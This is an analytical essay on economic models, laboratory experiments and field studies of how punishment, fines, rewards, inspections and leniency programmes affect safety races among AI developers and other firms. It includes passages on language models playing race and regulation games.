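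To predict what developers do, Han and colleagues simulate 100 of them, who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. SAFE play is more likely to prevail if it earns more on average against an even mix of SAFE and UNSAFE rivals, which in a short race requires r > 1 − 1/(3s). But two SAFE developers earn more than two UNSAFE ones whenever r > 1 − 1/s. These two boundaries produce three zones, shown here for s = 1.5.

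| Disaster risk | Better for both developers | What spreads by imitation | Effect of punishing all UNSAFE play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 (innovation zone) | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | Can suppress useful risk-taking |
| 0.33 to 0.78 (dilemma zone) | SAFE | UNSAFE | Reduces UNSAFE play |
| Above 0.78 (compliance zone) | SAFE | SAFE | Little or none |

Only the dilemma zone resembles the prisoner's dilemma. It grows with the number of competitors, extending to a risk of 0.94 with five, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer that will cut corners and win. Retaliation doesn't shrink the zone. Starting SAFE and then copying a rival's last move works well in many repeated games, but in a short race the careless developer has usually won by the time its rival retaliates.

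### Why punishment can go too far

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), SAFE developers can punish UNSAFE rivals by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. Punishing also slows the punisher, but in the dilemma zone it works even when it is very wasteful. If punishment stops both developers completely, it favours safety throughout the zone, because the UNSAFE developer can no longer win the prize.

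Punishment causes problems when it slows the punisher only a little and its rival a lot. Suppose the punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to reduce an UNSAFE rival's speed by 1. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins the whole prize without risking disaster. Developers copy this strategy even in the innovation zone, where two UNSAFE developers would earn more than two SAFE ones. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

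That verdict depends on whose losses count. The model measures welfare by the developers' average payoff and leaves out harm to the public. An extension in which a disaster also hurts the rival developer does not change the boundaries for short races. If a disaster harmed the public as much as it harmed the developer, UNSAFE play would stop being worthwhile overall at a risk of about 0.17 instead of 0.33. If it harmed the public nine times as much, the limit would be about 0.03. Much of what the model treats as useful innovation would then be reckless, and punishing it would be right.

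Rewards avoid over-regulation altogether because they leave the innovation zone undisturbed. A rewarder plays SAFE and gives up some speed to help a SAFE rival go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Rewarders never become common, because a SAFE developer does better by accepting help and giving none. But they do help SAFE play displace UNSAFE play. In one example, the rewarder gives up 1.5 of speed and its rival gains 3, which lowers the risk at which rewarders can compete with UNSAFE play from 0.78 to 0.44. In the dilemma zone, punishment does at least as well as rewards unless the rewarder gives up a lot of speed and the reward is very effective. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

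That advice is hard to apply to frontier AI because the risk is uncertain and possibly enormous. The rewards in this model also work by making safe developers faster, so they would be of little use to a government that thinks the whole race is moving too quickly.

### Punishing only those who promised

A regulator that could tell which zone a race was in would punish UNSAFE play in the dilemma zone but not in the innovation zone. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modeled a rule that does not require this knowledge in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Before the race, two developers may agree to play SAFE, at a small cost. The agreement binds only if both accept. Only a developer that accepts and then cheats is punished, so one that refuses may play UNSAFE openly.

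In this model, agreements can restrain even a careless developer that could refuse them, because the developers that favour agreements play UNSAFE against anyone who turns one down. Refusing therefore earns 77(1 − r), not the 152.4(1 − r) a developer would earn by racing alone. Two developers that sign and keep their word earn 51 each, before the cost of signing. This is more than refusing earns once r passes 0.34, almost exactly where the dilemma zone begins. Above that point, UNSAFE play becomes much rarer than under punishment alone if that punishment is inefficient. At lower values of r, refusing earns more and useful risk-taking continues.

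The agreement depends on effective punishment of developers who sign it and then cheat. When punishment reduces the punisher's speed by 0.3 and the cheat's by 1, cheating almost disappears. When it reduces both speeds by 1, the punisher stops while the cheat continues at 0.5 and eventually wins the prize, so some developers sign and cheat. An outside institution can punish cheats instead, so that honest developers don't lose speed, but its sanctions must still be strong enough. Reducing a cheat's speed by only 0.5 leaves it moving as fast as an honest developer, and more UNSAFE play persists in the dilemma zone.

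The scheme also needs a credible threat to race against those who refuse. Anthropic's current policy partly provides such a threat, since it makes no firm promise for cases where a competitor is close and careless. But a developer that believes racing could kill everyone might not carry out the threat, and a rival that knew this could refuse to sign and race alone. The scheme does not protect the public if both developers refuse because the risk to themselves is small.

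### Customers, journalists and regulators

In the models so far, punishment has a fixed size and always falls on the right developer. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) make the regulator a player with its own interests. Regulators pay for thorough audits and gain when customers adopt AI, for instance through taxes on sales. Customers follow the advice of journalists, who decide whether to investigate properly.

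In the main example, a developer earns 4 when customers adopt its product, safety costs it 0.5, and the fine for unsafe development is 1.5. If journalists report accurately on developers, customers reject unsafe products. A safe developer then earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns nothing, so developers comply and the regulator has no reason to pay for audits. If journalists report on regulators instead, customers adopt AI only where regulators enforce the rules. An unsafe developer can still sell there, but the fine reduces its earnings to 2.5, so it earns more by complying. This outcome lasts only if the fine exceeds the cost of safety and the regulator's income from adoption exceeds the cost of its audits. When audits cost 5 and adoption brings in only 4, regulators stop enforcing.

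Journalists also need an incentive to report accurately, because accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development increases when correct stories earn them little credit and wrong ones do little damage to their reputations. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models customers who deal with a developer repeatedly and decide how often to check its products. Stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe developers persist or even take over. The strength of punishment is again fixed, because the regulator is not a player in the model.

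These models describe the sale of defective products better than they describe races. Customers can refuse a product they know is unsafe, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have been customers. Developers in the Balabanova model do not compete with each other for a final prize. Its regulators can be lazy or underfunded, but nobody lobbies them or offers them jobs. The model also leaves out governments that want a national company to win.

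### Developers that think ahead

Imitation is an odd way to model a handful of frontier developers, because they employ people to predict what rivals will do and cannot watch many races finish before copying the winners. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models playing a version of the race adopted extreme policies, while people's choices varied more. A few fixed strategies may therefore describe human decision-makers poorly.

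The payoffs in Han and colleagues' model lead to different outcomes if developers calculate their best replies instead of imitating. Against a SAFE rival, playing SAFE is better once the disaster risk, r, exceeds 0.67, because its payoff of 51 is then higher than the 152.4(1 − r) from playing UNSAFE. Against an UNSAFE rival, playing SAFE is better only when r exceeds 0.99. Between those values, mutual safety and mutual racing are both stable, because each developer does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Safety is therefore less secure than it looked in the compliance zone, where imitation leads to it without intervention.

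Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a model of two firms that look ahead. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. They race if that risk is low, but if it is high, the leader deliberately slows down so that safety work can keep up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last.

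Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race, and safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed. Pacing together would then lower each firm's profit growth by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if racing carries at least a 10% yearly risk of disaster. This condition is demanding, partly because the firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took society's losses into account, which is roughly what liability is meant to achieve.

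When racing and pacing are both stable, trust that the rival will hold back can again substitute for a larger penalty. Secrecy undermines that trust. If a firm can hide new capabilities until release, a longer delay before release lets it build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes cheating more attractive. In Armstrong's one-shot race, knowing more about rivals mostly adds to the danger, but here transparency helps because firms can react to what they see.

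*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could also lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. As in Armstrong's model, the result depends on how much worse it is to lose safely than to win.

### Keeping a rival out by sharing

A leader can also discourage a rival from racing by sharing technology that the rival would stop receiving if it raced. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider two states, one of them ahead, that are trying to develop transformative AI. Neither knows how many discoveries this will take, and research by either state sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. Under the proposed deal, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research of its own. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to develop transformative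 AI first, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is doing research.

Whether the leader and the laggard accept the deal often depends on the gap between them. In one worked example, losing the race harms a state four times as much as winning benefits it. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. When it is two behind, both sides accept. At three or more, the leader feels secure enough to stop sharing. When Stafford and Trager lower the harm to equal the benefit, the leader will not share at any gap, so higher stakes can make cooperation easier.

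Paying the laggard money not to race can fail where sharing technology succeeds. If the leader pays in money, the gap widens until the leader no longer fears a race and stops paying. A laggard that foresees this starts racing earlier, so the deal never takes effect. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep honoring the deal.

Such a deal can sometimes hold without verification. In one variant, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard may still choose not to if transformative AI is probably far off or accidents are likely or damaging, because it would have to pay for the research and risk an accident that reveals it. In another variant, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. That deal may collapse if, through bad luck, the leader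 has nothing new to share. In each variant, only one side lacks information, and the deal holds only for some parameter values.

Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Such a deal is harder to make for AI, because ideas spread quickly and a leader has less to offer a rival that can copy its technology. The deal also would not slow the leader. The leader might be more careful without a rival close behind, but the model does not include spending on safety, so it cannot test this.

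### Numbers that nobody has measured

The thresholds in these models depend on inputs that are mostly assumptions. Han and colleagues chose s = 1.5, which means a developer who ignores safety moves 50% faster. If the true gain were 10%, the innovation zone would end at a risk of 0.09 instead of 0.33, and over-regulation would be a much smaller worry. If ignoring safety doubled a developer's speed, the zone would extend to 0.5. The number of rounds is also fixed. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a public scandal over unsafe AI might lengthen the race, and that several separate races may have to succeed before anyone builds general AI. AI that speeds up its own development would change s and W during the race, which a model with constant values cannot represent.

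Some recent models are meant to be more realistic. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a calibrated period of rapid AI progress to separate three reasons why a company might race: it discounts the future, others bear part of the danger, and it wants to win the contest. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates pauses that inspectors can verify, but its calibration is based on what it calls "uncertain illustrative targets", and it assumes the values that governments place on each outcome. These models can therefore show that a sanction is likely to fail in a short race if it leaves the prize unchanged, but they cannot be used to estimate how large a fine would deter OpenAI or Google.

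## Laboratory experiments on punishment and cooperation

Race models must rely on assumptions about how developers make decisions. In laboratory experiments, researchers can observe whether people cooperate with rivals and whether they pay to punish those who don't, usually with small sums of real money at stake.

### Paying to punish

Most of this research uses the public-goods game, which extends the developers' dilemma to more players. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play it in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a joint project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the giver. If all four gave everything, each earned 32 tokens instead of 20. But a student got back only 0.4 of each token given, so each did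 best by giving nothing while the others gave.

The students also played ten rounds in which they saw what each member had given and could then punish each other. One punishment point cost the punisher a token and took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. Further points cost more, up to 30 tokens for ten. Some groups stayed together, while others changed members at random every round. A selfish player would never pay to punish strangers, and other selfish players would foresee this and give nothing. The students' average contributions, out of 20 tokens, show that they behaved very differently.

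| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups, students who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points, which cut their earnings for the round by about two-thirds. The threat alone had an effect, since students who first played without punishment gave more as soon as it became available, before anyone had used it. Fehr and Gächter think anger made the threat credible, because free riders provoked strong negative emotions in those who had contributed. A company that answers to shareholders may be less willing to lose money punishing others out of anger.

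Some people also punish those who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, where each token spent on punishment took three from the target. In Boston, students punished almost no one except those who had given less than the punisher. In cities such as Muscat and Athens, they often punished people who had given as much or more. With punishment available, average contributions ranged across cities from 29% to 90% of the tokens. In cities where students punished cooperators more, punishment did less to make free riders contribute.

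Revenge partly explains why some students punished cooperators. Students who were punished in one round spent more on punishing cooperators in the next. They could not see who had punished them, but cooperators were the most likely to have done it. Retaliation would be easier among a handful of AI companies, because a developer could often guess which rival had reported it. Herrmann and colleagues also found more punishment of cooperators in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation.

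Even where punishment raises contributions, it can leave a group poorer. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 360 versions of a public goods game on 7,100 online participants, varying 14 features such as group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But after counting the costs to punishers and their targets, groups achieved 63% of the possible gain from cooperation, down from 71% without punishment. A second wave tested 20 new settings more precisely. The average loss was smaller and might be due to chance, but the effect of punishment still ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain across settings.

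Whether players could chat was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. Longer games made punishment more useful only if players could talk, and the harm a punishment did relative to its cost hardly mattered. This is a problem for AI companies, because antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to discuss how they will restrain each other. Lost welfare is less of a concern when a government does the punishing, because a fine moves money to the treasury instead of destroying it, as a punishment point does. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 553 people, 53 of them academics, to predict the results in the new settings. None did as well as a statistical model fitted to the first wave, and the academics did no better than the rest. This is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of confident forecasts about how sanctions would work among AI developers.

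### Fines and betrayal in cartels

A cartel is a group of companies that agree to keep prices high instead of competing. This cooperation harms their customers, so the authorities want it to fail. Cartel experiments show how fines affect competing firms and how a few rivals hold each other to an agreement that no court will enforce.

In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) had students play two competing firms that set prices between 0 and 12. Without cooperation, each firm should charge 3 and earn 100. If both charged 9, each would earn 180, but if one secretly cut its price to 7, it would earn 296 and the other would earn 20. Two players formed a cartel by agreeing to discuss prices, but either could then break any agreement they reached. Where cartels were illegal, an authority detected them with a fixed probability and fined both members.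 Players could also report their own cartel before or after they saw each other's prices. Four groups of students played under different rules.

| Rule | Cartels | Average prices |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | Most common | Above the competitive level |
| Fines only | Fewer | Higher than with no enforcement |
| Fines, with leniency for the first to report | Fewer still | Lower than with fines only, but not lower than with no enforcement |
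| Fines, with a reward for reporting | A few, mostly formed to betray the partner | Competitive level |

Fines deterred some cartels but strengthened the others. When a partner cheated on the agreed price, the victim could report the cartel, even though both then paid the fine. That threat discouraged cheating and kept prices high, much as costly punishment had sustained contributions in the public-goods game. Under leniency, players no longer used reports to punish cheating, so the threat disappeared. The cartels that survived under leniency were still more stable than cartels without any enforcement. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that players expected especially low prices after a betrayal and a report, which made betrayal less attractive. After a member cheated and reported under leniency, the two players almost never formed a cartel again.

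Earlier experiments with three firms gave partly different results. In one, leniency lowered prices and made cartels less stable. In another, which lasted a single round, rewards deterred no more cartels than leniency did. Bigoni and colleagues attribute such differences to experimental design, above all to whether a player can report the cartel before rivals discover that the player has cut its price. Leniency programmes in real markets may be just as sensitive to details of design.

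The unintended effect of fines is encouraging for developers trying to keep a pact to slow down, because a sanction that hurts both sides can keep two rivals loyal to an agreement. The success of rewards matters more for a regulator. Someone inside a company usually knows that it skipped a safety test, and a large reward might persuade them to report it. But the students who reported were playing rival firms that profited from each other's fines, whereas an employee who reports an employer may lose their career.

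### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can encourage the conduct it targets. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where teachers had to stay behind when parents came late. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child (then less than $3) for parents more than ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing. The number of late parents rose significantly at the centres with the fine and did not fall when those centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks.

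The best-known explanation, which Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) call "intuitively powerful", is that the fine worked as a price, so parents felt they were buying extra care and no longer felt obliged to be on time. Gneezy and Rustichini also stress that penalties are usually added to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't specify what happens if someone breaks it. Parents who had feared losing their place, for example, could infer from the fine that lateness would cost them only 10 shekels. They would still know this after the fine was removed, which could explain why lateness stayed high.

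How far the Haifa result generalizes is disputed. A French city that fined late parents reported the opposite effect after a year. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. The city justified the fine by the burden on staff rather than by the cost. The Haifa study did not test a large fine, so it does not contradict the economists' condition that a penalty has to exceed the gain.

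The danger for AI developers is fines that are trivial next to revenue. A company earning $40 billion a year could treat a $1 million fine for releasing an untested model as a fee. It would also learn that the government doesn't consider the offense serious, and staff who had argued for testing would find it harder to win the next argument. Companies already treat most rules as costs, so they may have less sense of obligation to lose than parents do. But frontier developers do some safety work that no law requires, and a token fine could weaken whatever conviction motivates it.

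### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the race model of Han and colleagues into a game and analyzed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Two players acted as rival companies and chose SAFE or UNSAFE in each round. UNSAFE was again faster and paid more. Players could see each other's previous move and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

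The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, which varied between players. The table compares players' choices with what fixed strategies would earn on average.

| Maximum risk | Both always SAFE | Both always UNSAFE | UNSAFE against a SAFE rival | Observed share of UNSAFE choices |
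|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play SAFE more often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. The setback resembles a penalty that grows with careless conduct, so this is a poor result for deterrence. People facing a 10% maximum did play UNSAFE more often, but the researchers added that group later and recruited a much larger share of it from South Africa. The gap is not statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality and other personal characteristics.

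Some of the careless play was sensible, because a player who is always SAFE against an UNSAFE rival earns only 5.4, and racing as well earns slightly more even at a maximum risk of 90%. The loser also faces no risk of a setback, so the penalty hardly affects a player who is behind unless that player catches up. As in the models with forward-looking developers, mutual safety and mutual racing can each last at maximum risks of 60% and 90%.

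The rival's last move affected players' choices more than the size of the risk did. After a rival played UNSAFE, the odds that a player would do the same roughly doubled. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. Players who were behind played UNSAFE more often when both players had just played SAFE, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. After a player's own UNSAFE move, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. If carelessness spreads by imitation, stopping one developer early could keep others careful, but the experiment could not test this because it had no regulator and did not let players talk.

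Language models playing the same game varied widely. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, the share of UNSAFE choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for one of Google's Gemini models, compared with 56% for people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 played UNSAFE almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Economists expect a calculating company to respond to a penalty this way, but people did not. But just describing the company's executive as more or less fond of risk changed models' UNSAFE play by 51 to 98 percentage points. In a test of its understanding of the game, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

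In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models played regulators, developers and users. Developers and regulators tended to behave worse when users' trust depended on how well regulators did their job than when users trusted them fully. If deterrence had worked, the threat of losing users' trust should have improved their conduct. This is weak evidence about companies, because small changes in prompt wording can alter what models do.

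### From students to companies

Frontier developers are few, they face the same rivals year after year, and each can see when another releases a model. Students in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups cooperated almost fully under similar conditions. But those students knew exactly how much everyone had contributed. A developer cannot see which tests a rival skipped before a release, so it cannot punish the rival for skipping them.

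The small stakes could bias the results in either direction. Fehr and Gächter's students earned $34 on average, so punishing a free rider cost them little. A chief executive who had to sacrifice a quarter's profits to punish a careless rival might decline. But a company with lawyers and analysts would probably notice the difference between a 60% and a 90% chance of losing everything, even if people playing online for £2 did not. The race experiment may therefore understate how strongly companies respond to penalties. None of these games included a catastrophe. Players could lose only their earnings, so the results cannot show whether fear of a disaster would make rivals more careful.

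The experimenters also fixed the rules, so participants, like the developers in the race models, could not lobby the authority or hire away its inspectors. A real developer facing a $2 billion penalty can try both, and may find this cheaper than complying.

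## Statistical studies of inspections, fines and cartel enforcement

Statistical studies of enforcement use data on real companies instead of students. The main difficulty is that regulators tend to target the worst offenders, so punished companies can look worse than unpunished ones even where punishment works. The most convincing studies use cases where chance decided which companies an inspector visited.

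### Inspections by lottery

California's workplace-safety regulator chose some of the firms it inspected at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that had not been inspected, all in industries with high injury rates. After an inspection, injuries fell by an average of 9.5% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs or were more likely to close.

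A US Department of Labor review with the same title as the study rated this evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw but were not selected, so they chose comparison firms by matching on industry and region. The two groups may have differed in ways that the data did not show. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited.

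Between 2001 and 2010, the US workplace-safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), chose by lottery which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces to inspect, which allowed a cleaner test of whether inspections work. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years than those not chosen. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

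That 3% understates the effect of an actual inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and later visited 24% of those not chosen in the lottery. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, close to the California result. The 3% is still the more cautious figure, because the researchers committed to that test in advance. Either way, the benefit is modest, but an inspection cost OSHA only about $3,400.

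Some of this benefit has little to do with deterrence. An inspector who points out an unguarded machine may prevent an injury even if the owner does not fear a fine. Inspectors of a frontier model could offer less of this help, because they often would not know what to fix.

### When one plant's fine changes its neighbours

Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied general deterrence directly in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*. They followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills whose permits limited their monthly discharges of two water pollutants. From 1988 to 1996, regulators recorded 423 violations and imposed only 24 fines. The fines averaged $48,000 each, which works out to about $2,700 per violation.

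Such small penalties had a surprisingly large effect. Shimshack and Ward estimated that a fine on any mill reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, with about 64% fewer violations in the first year and 27% fewer in the second. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect. *Enforcement and over-compliance*, by the same economists, reports that many mills already well within their limits cut their discharges further after another mill was fined.

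The study's main weakness is that the mills reported their own discharges. A mill that feared a fine might have falsified its reports instead of cleaning its water. Shimshack and Ward compared months with and without an inspector on site and found no significant difference in reported violations. This comparison would not detect false reports from a mill that cut its discharges whenever an inspector arrived, although employees also risked prison for falsifying a report. The estimate is also large for one based on only 24 fines, imposed by eight authorities.

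Publicity can also deter violations. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about most penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) compared violations near workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff to violations near workplaces with penalties just below it. The two groups should be alike except for the publicity. A press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres.

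The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the published version of Johnson's paper, equates one press release with 210 inspections. An earlier draft of the paper put the figure at 40 or more, so the exact number is not very reliable. The comparison applies only to penalties near the cutoff.

Workplaces improved only where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions. AI researchers might have similar leverage without a union, because they are scarce and rival companies want to hire them. But they would use it to demand safety testing only if they cared more about that than about their stock options.

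### What managers know about penalties

A fine can deter other companies only if their managers hear about it. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, picked eight serious penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency had publicized, then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same states and industries.

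Almost all respondents (89%) could recall a fine on some other company, but only 42% recognized the publicized case from their own industry. The typical respondent could think of eight fines nationwide over the previous year or two, although Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. When asked to guess the fine in the publicized case, 68% of those who answered gave about a tenth of the actual amount.

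Even so, 63% said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most often they reviewed their programme, but 32% had installed new equipment. Facilities whose managers saw a higher risk of detection and a fine were no more likely to have acted, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that companies calculate expected penalties. Thornton and colleagues conclude that most firms were already trying to comply, and that news of a penalty reminded them to check their procedures and reassured them that competitors who cheated were being caught.

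In an AI race, a visible penalty on one developer could reassure its more cautious rivals in the same way, even if the amount is too small to deter anyone.

These surveys measure what managers say they did. Managers who take compliance seriously may also follow enforcement news more closely, in which case the news isn't what made them careful. About 70% of the facilities had fewer than 100 employees, and larger ones were more likely to report taking action. That may help explain why the paper mills, all of them major dischargers, seem to have reacted so strongly to each other's fines.

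Other surveys suggest that regular inspection matters more than an occasional spectacular penalty. For *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) interviewed managers of chemical and electroplating plants and found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than hearing about particular cases. Oregon's environmental regulator, DEQ, found that 38% of companies had made changes after hearing about its inspections, but only 14% after hearing about penalties against others.

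### Laws, punishments and combinations

Reviews that pool many studies are much less encouraging than the research on paper mills. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) pooled research on offences ranging from price-fixing to pollution and calculated 25 average effects for different kinds of intervention. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. New laws alone had a tiny effect on companies, about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Punishments such as fines and prison had no consistent effect on either companies or individuals.

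Combinations of measures, such as punishment together with inspections, did better. For companies, their correlation with lower offending was 0.11, which is small (a perfect correlation would be 1) but statistically significant. The result for individuals was similar. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later meta-analysis of 58 studies by some of the same researchers, again found that only combinations deterred consistently. The researchers recommend regular inspections with a cooperative or educational component, backed by other measures.

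Punishment may look ineffective in these reviews partly because of how regulators choose targets. Most of the pooled studies used data from a single point in time, which cannot separate the effect of a fine from the misconduct that led to it. In Shimshack and Ward's simplest calculation, a paper mill that had received a formal warning seemed significantly more likely to break its pollution limits afterwards, but the pattern disappeared once they accounted for regulators' tendency to pursue the worst mills. Earlier pollution studies had also looked only at the punished plant, so they missed any effect on its neighbours.

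But Simpson and colleagues also found that studies without controls, or without an experimental design, tended to report stronger deterrence. Weak methods can therefore overstate deterrence as well as understate it. The evidence for combinations rests on 11 average results from snapshot studies, and no one has shown which combination works best.

The view that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity comes mostly from research on individual criminals. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, notes that crime statistics support this view while laboratory experiments support the opposite. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, managers at businesses covered by the US Clean Water Act responded as strongly to a larger hypothetical fine as to a more likely one, as Becker's condition predicts for a risk-neutral company.

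Shimshack and Ward's results seem to show that the certainty of a fine matters more than its size. Doubling a fine reduced violations by only about 7%, while imposing a fine at all cut them by almost two-thirds. But they assume in their equation that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, which partly builds in this result. The claim that certainty deters companies more than severity is therefore plausible but unproven.

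### How leniency turns cartel members against each other

Mills that break a discharge limit leave measurable traces, but cartel members hide what they do and have strong reasons to protect each other. A leniency programme gives them a reason to confess by sparing the first member who does so from punishment.

Suppose a cartel has two members, and each would pay a $100 million fine if the other confessed. While both stay silent, each expects to gain $25 million from continuing, after allowing for the risk that the authorities find the cartel on their own. Neither confesses if a member that confesses must pay the fine too. A leniency program waives the fine for the first member to confess.

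If a member thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its partner will confess first, it now gains nothing on average by staying silent, because an 80% chance of keeping $25 million is offset by a 20% chance of losing $100 million. If it thinks betrayal is any more likely, it should confess, and it knows that its partner is making the same calculation. An investigation makes the partnership still more fragile. If the expected gain from silence drops to $5 million, a perceived chance of betrayal of about 5% is enough to offset it.

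The United States redesigned its leniency programme in 1993 to make confessing less risky. According to Competition Policy International, the first applicant now gets amnesty almost automatically, even after an investigation has begun, provided the Justice Department does not already know of that company's part in the cartel.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested the effect of a leniency reform using 20 years of American cartel cases. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so he looked for a pattern in the discovered ones. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump as soon as it takes effect. If it also deters new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels to find. The data were consistent with both effects. This is good evidence, but it comes from one country and one reform. Other changes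 around the same time could have contributed, and the later fall in discoveries could also mean that the remaining cartels hid better.

Leniency has to cover every penalty a confessor fears. Peru began offering exemption from cartel fines in 1996, but *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) reports that nobody applied under that law. One likely reason is that prosecutors could still criminally charge anyone who confessed. Peru abolished the criminal offence in 2008, and the first application came in 2012. An AI developer might be equally reluctant to confess to a regulator if private litigants or another government could use its confession.

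Leniency also works only when the offender has an accomplice who could report the offence. A developer that secretly skips a test has no partner company that might report it first, and a developer that cheats on a pact to slow down deceives the other members instead of conspiring with them. Only the developer's own employees know about the violation, so a leniency programme for AI would have to offer immunity or rewards to employees as well as companies.

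### How many cartels are caught

Most estimates of the chance that a cartel is detected start from how long known cartels lasted. If the chance is the same every year, it equals one divided by the average lifetime, so cartels that last eight years on average have a 12.5% chance of being detected each year. Shorter average lifetimes therefore suggest more vigilant authorities. Galano and García Oré collected the published estimates and added their own for Peru.

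| Place | Basis of the estimate | Yearly chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Length of cartels | 12.8–17.4% |
| European Union | Length of cartels | 12.9–13.2% |
| Spain | Length of cartels | 10.7% |
| European Union | Repeat offenders | 10–20% |
| United States | Records of sanctions | 11.4–23.0% |
| Peru | Length of cartels | 18–31% |
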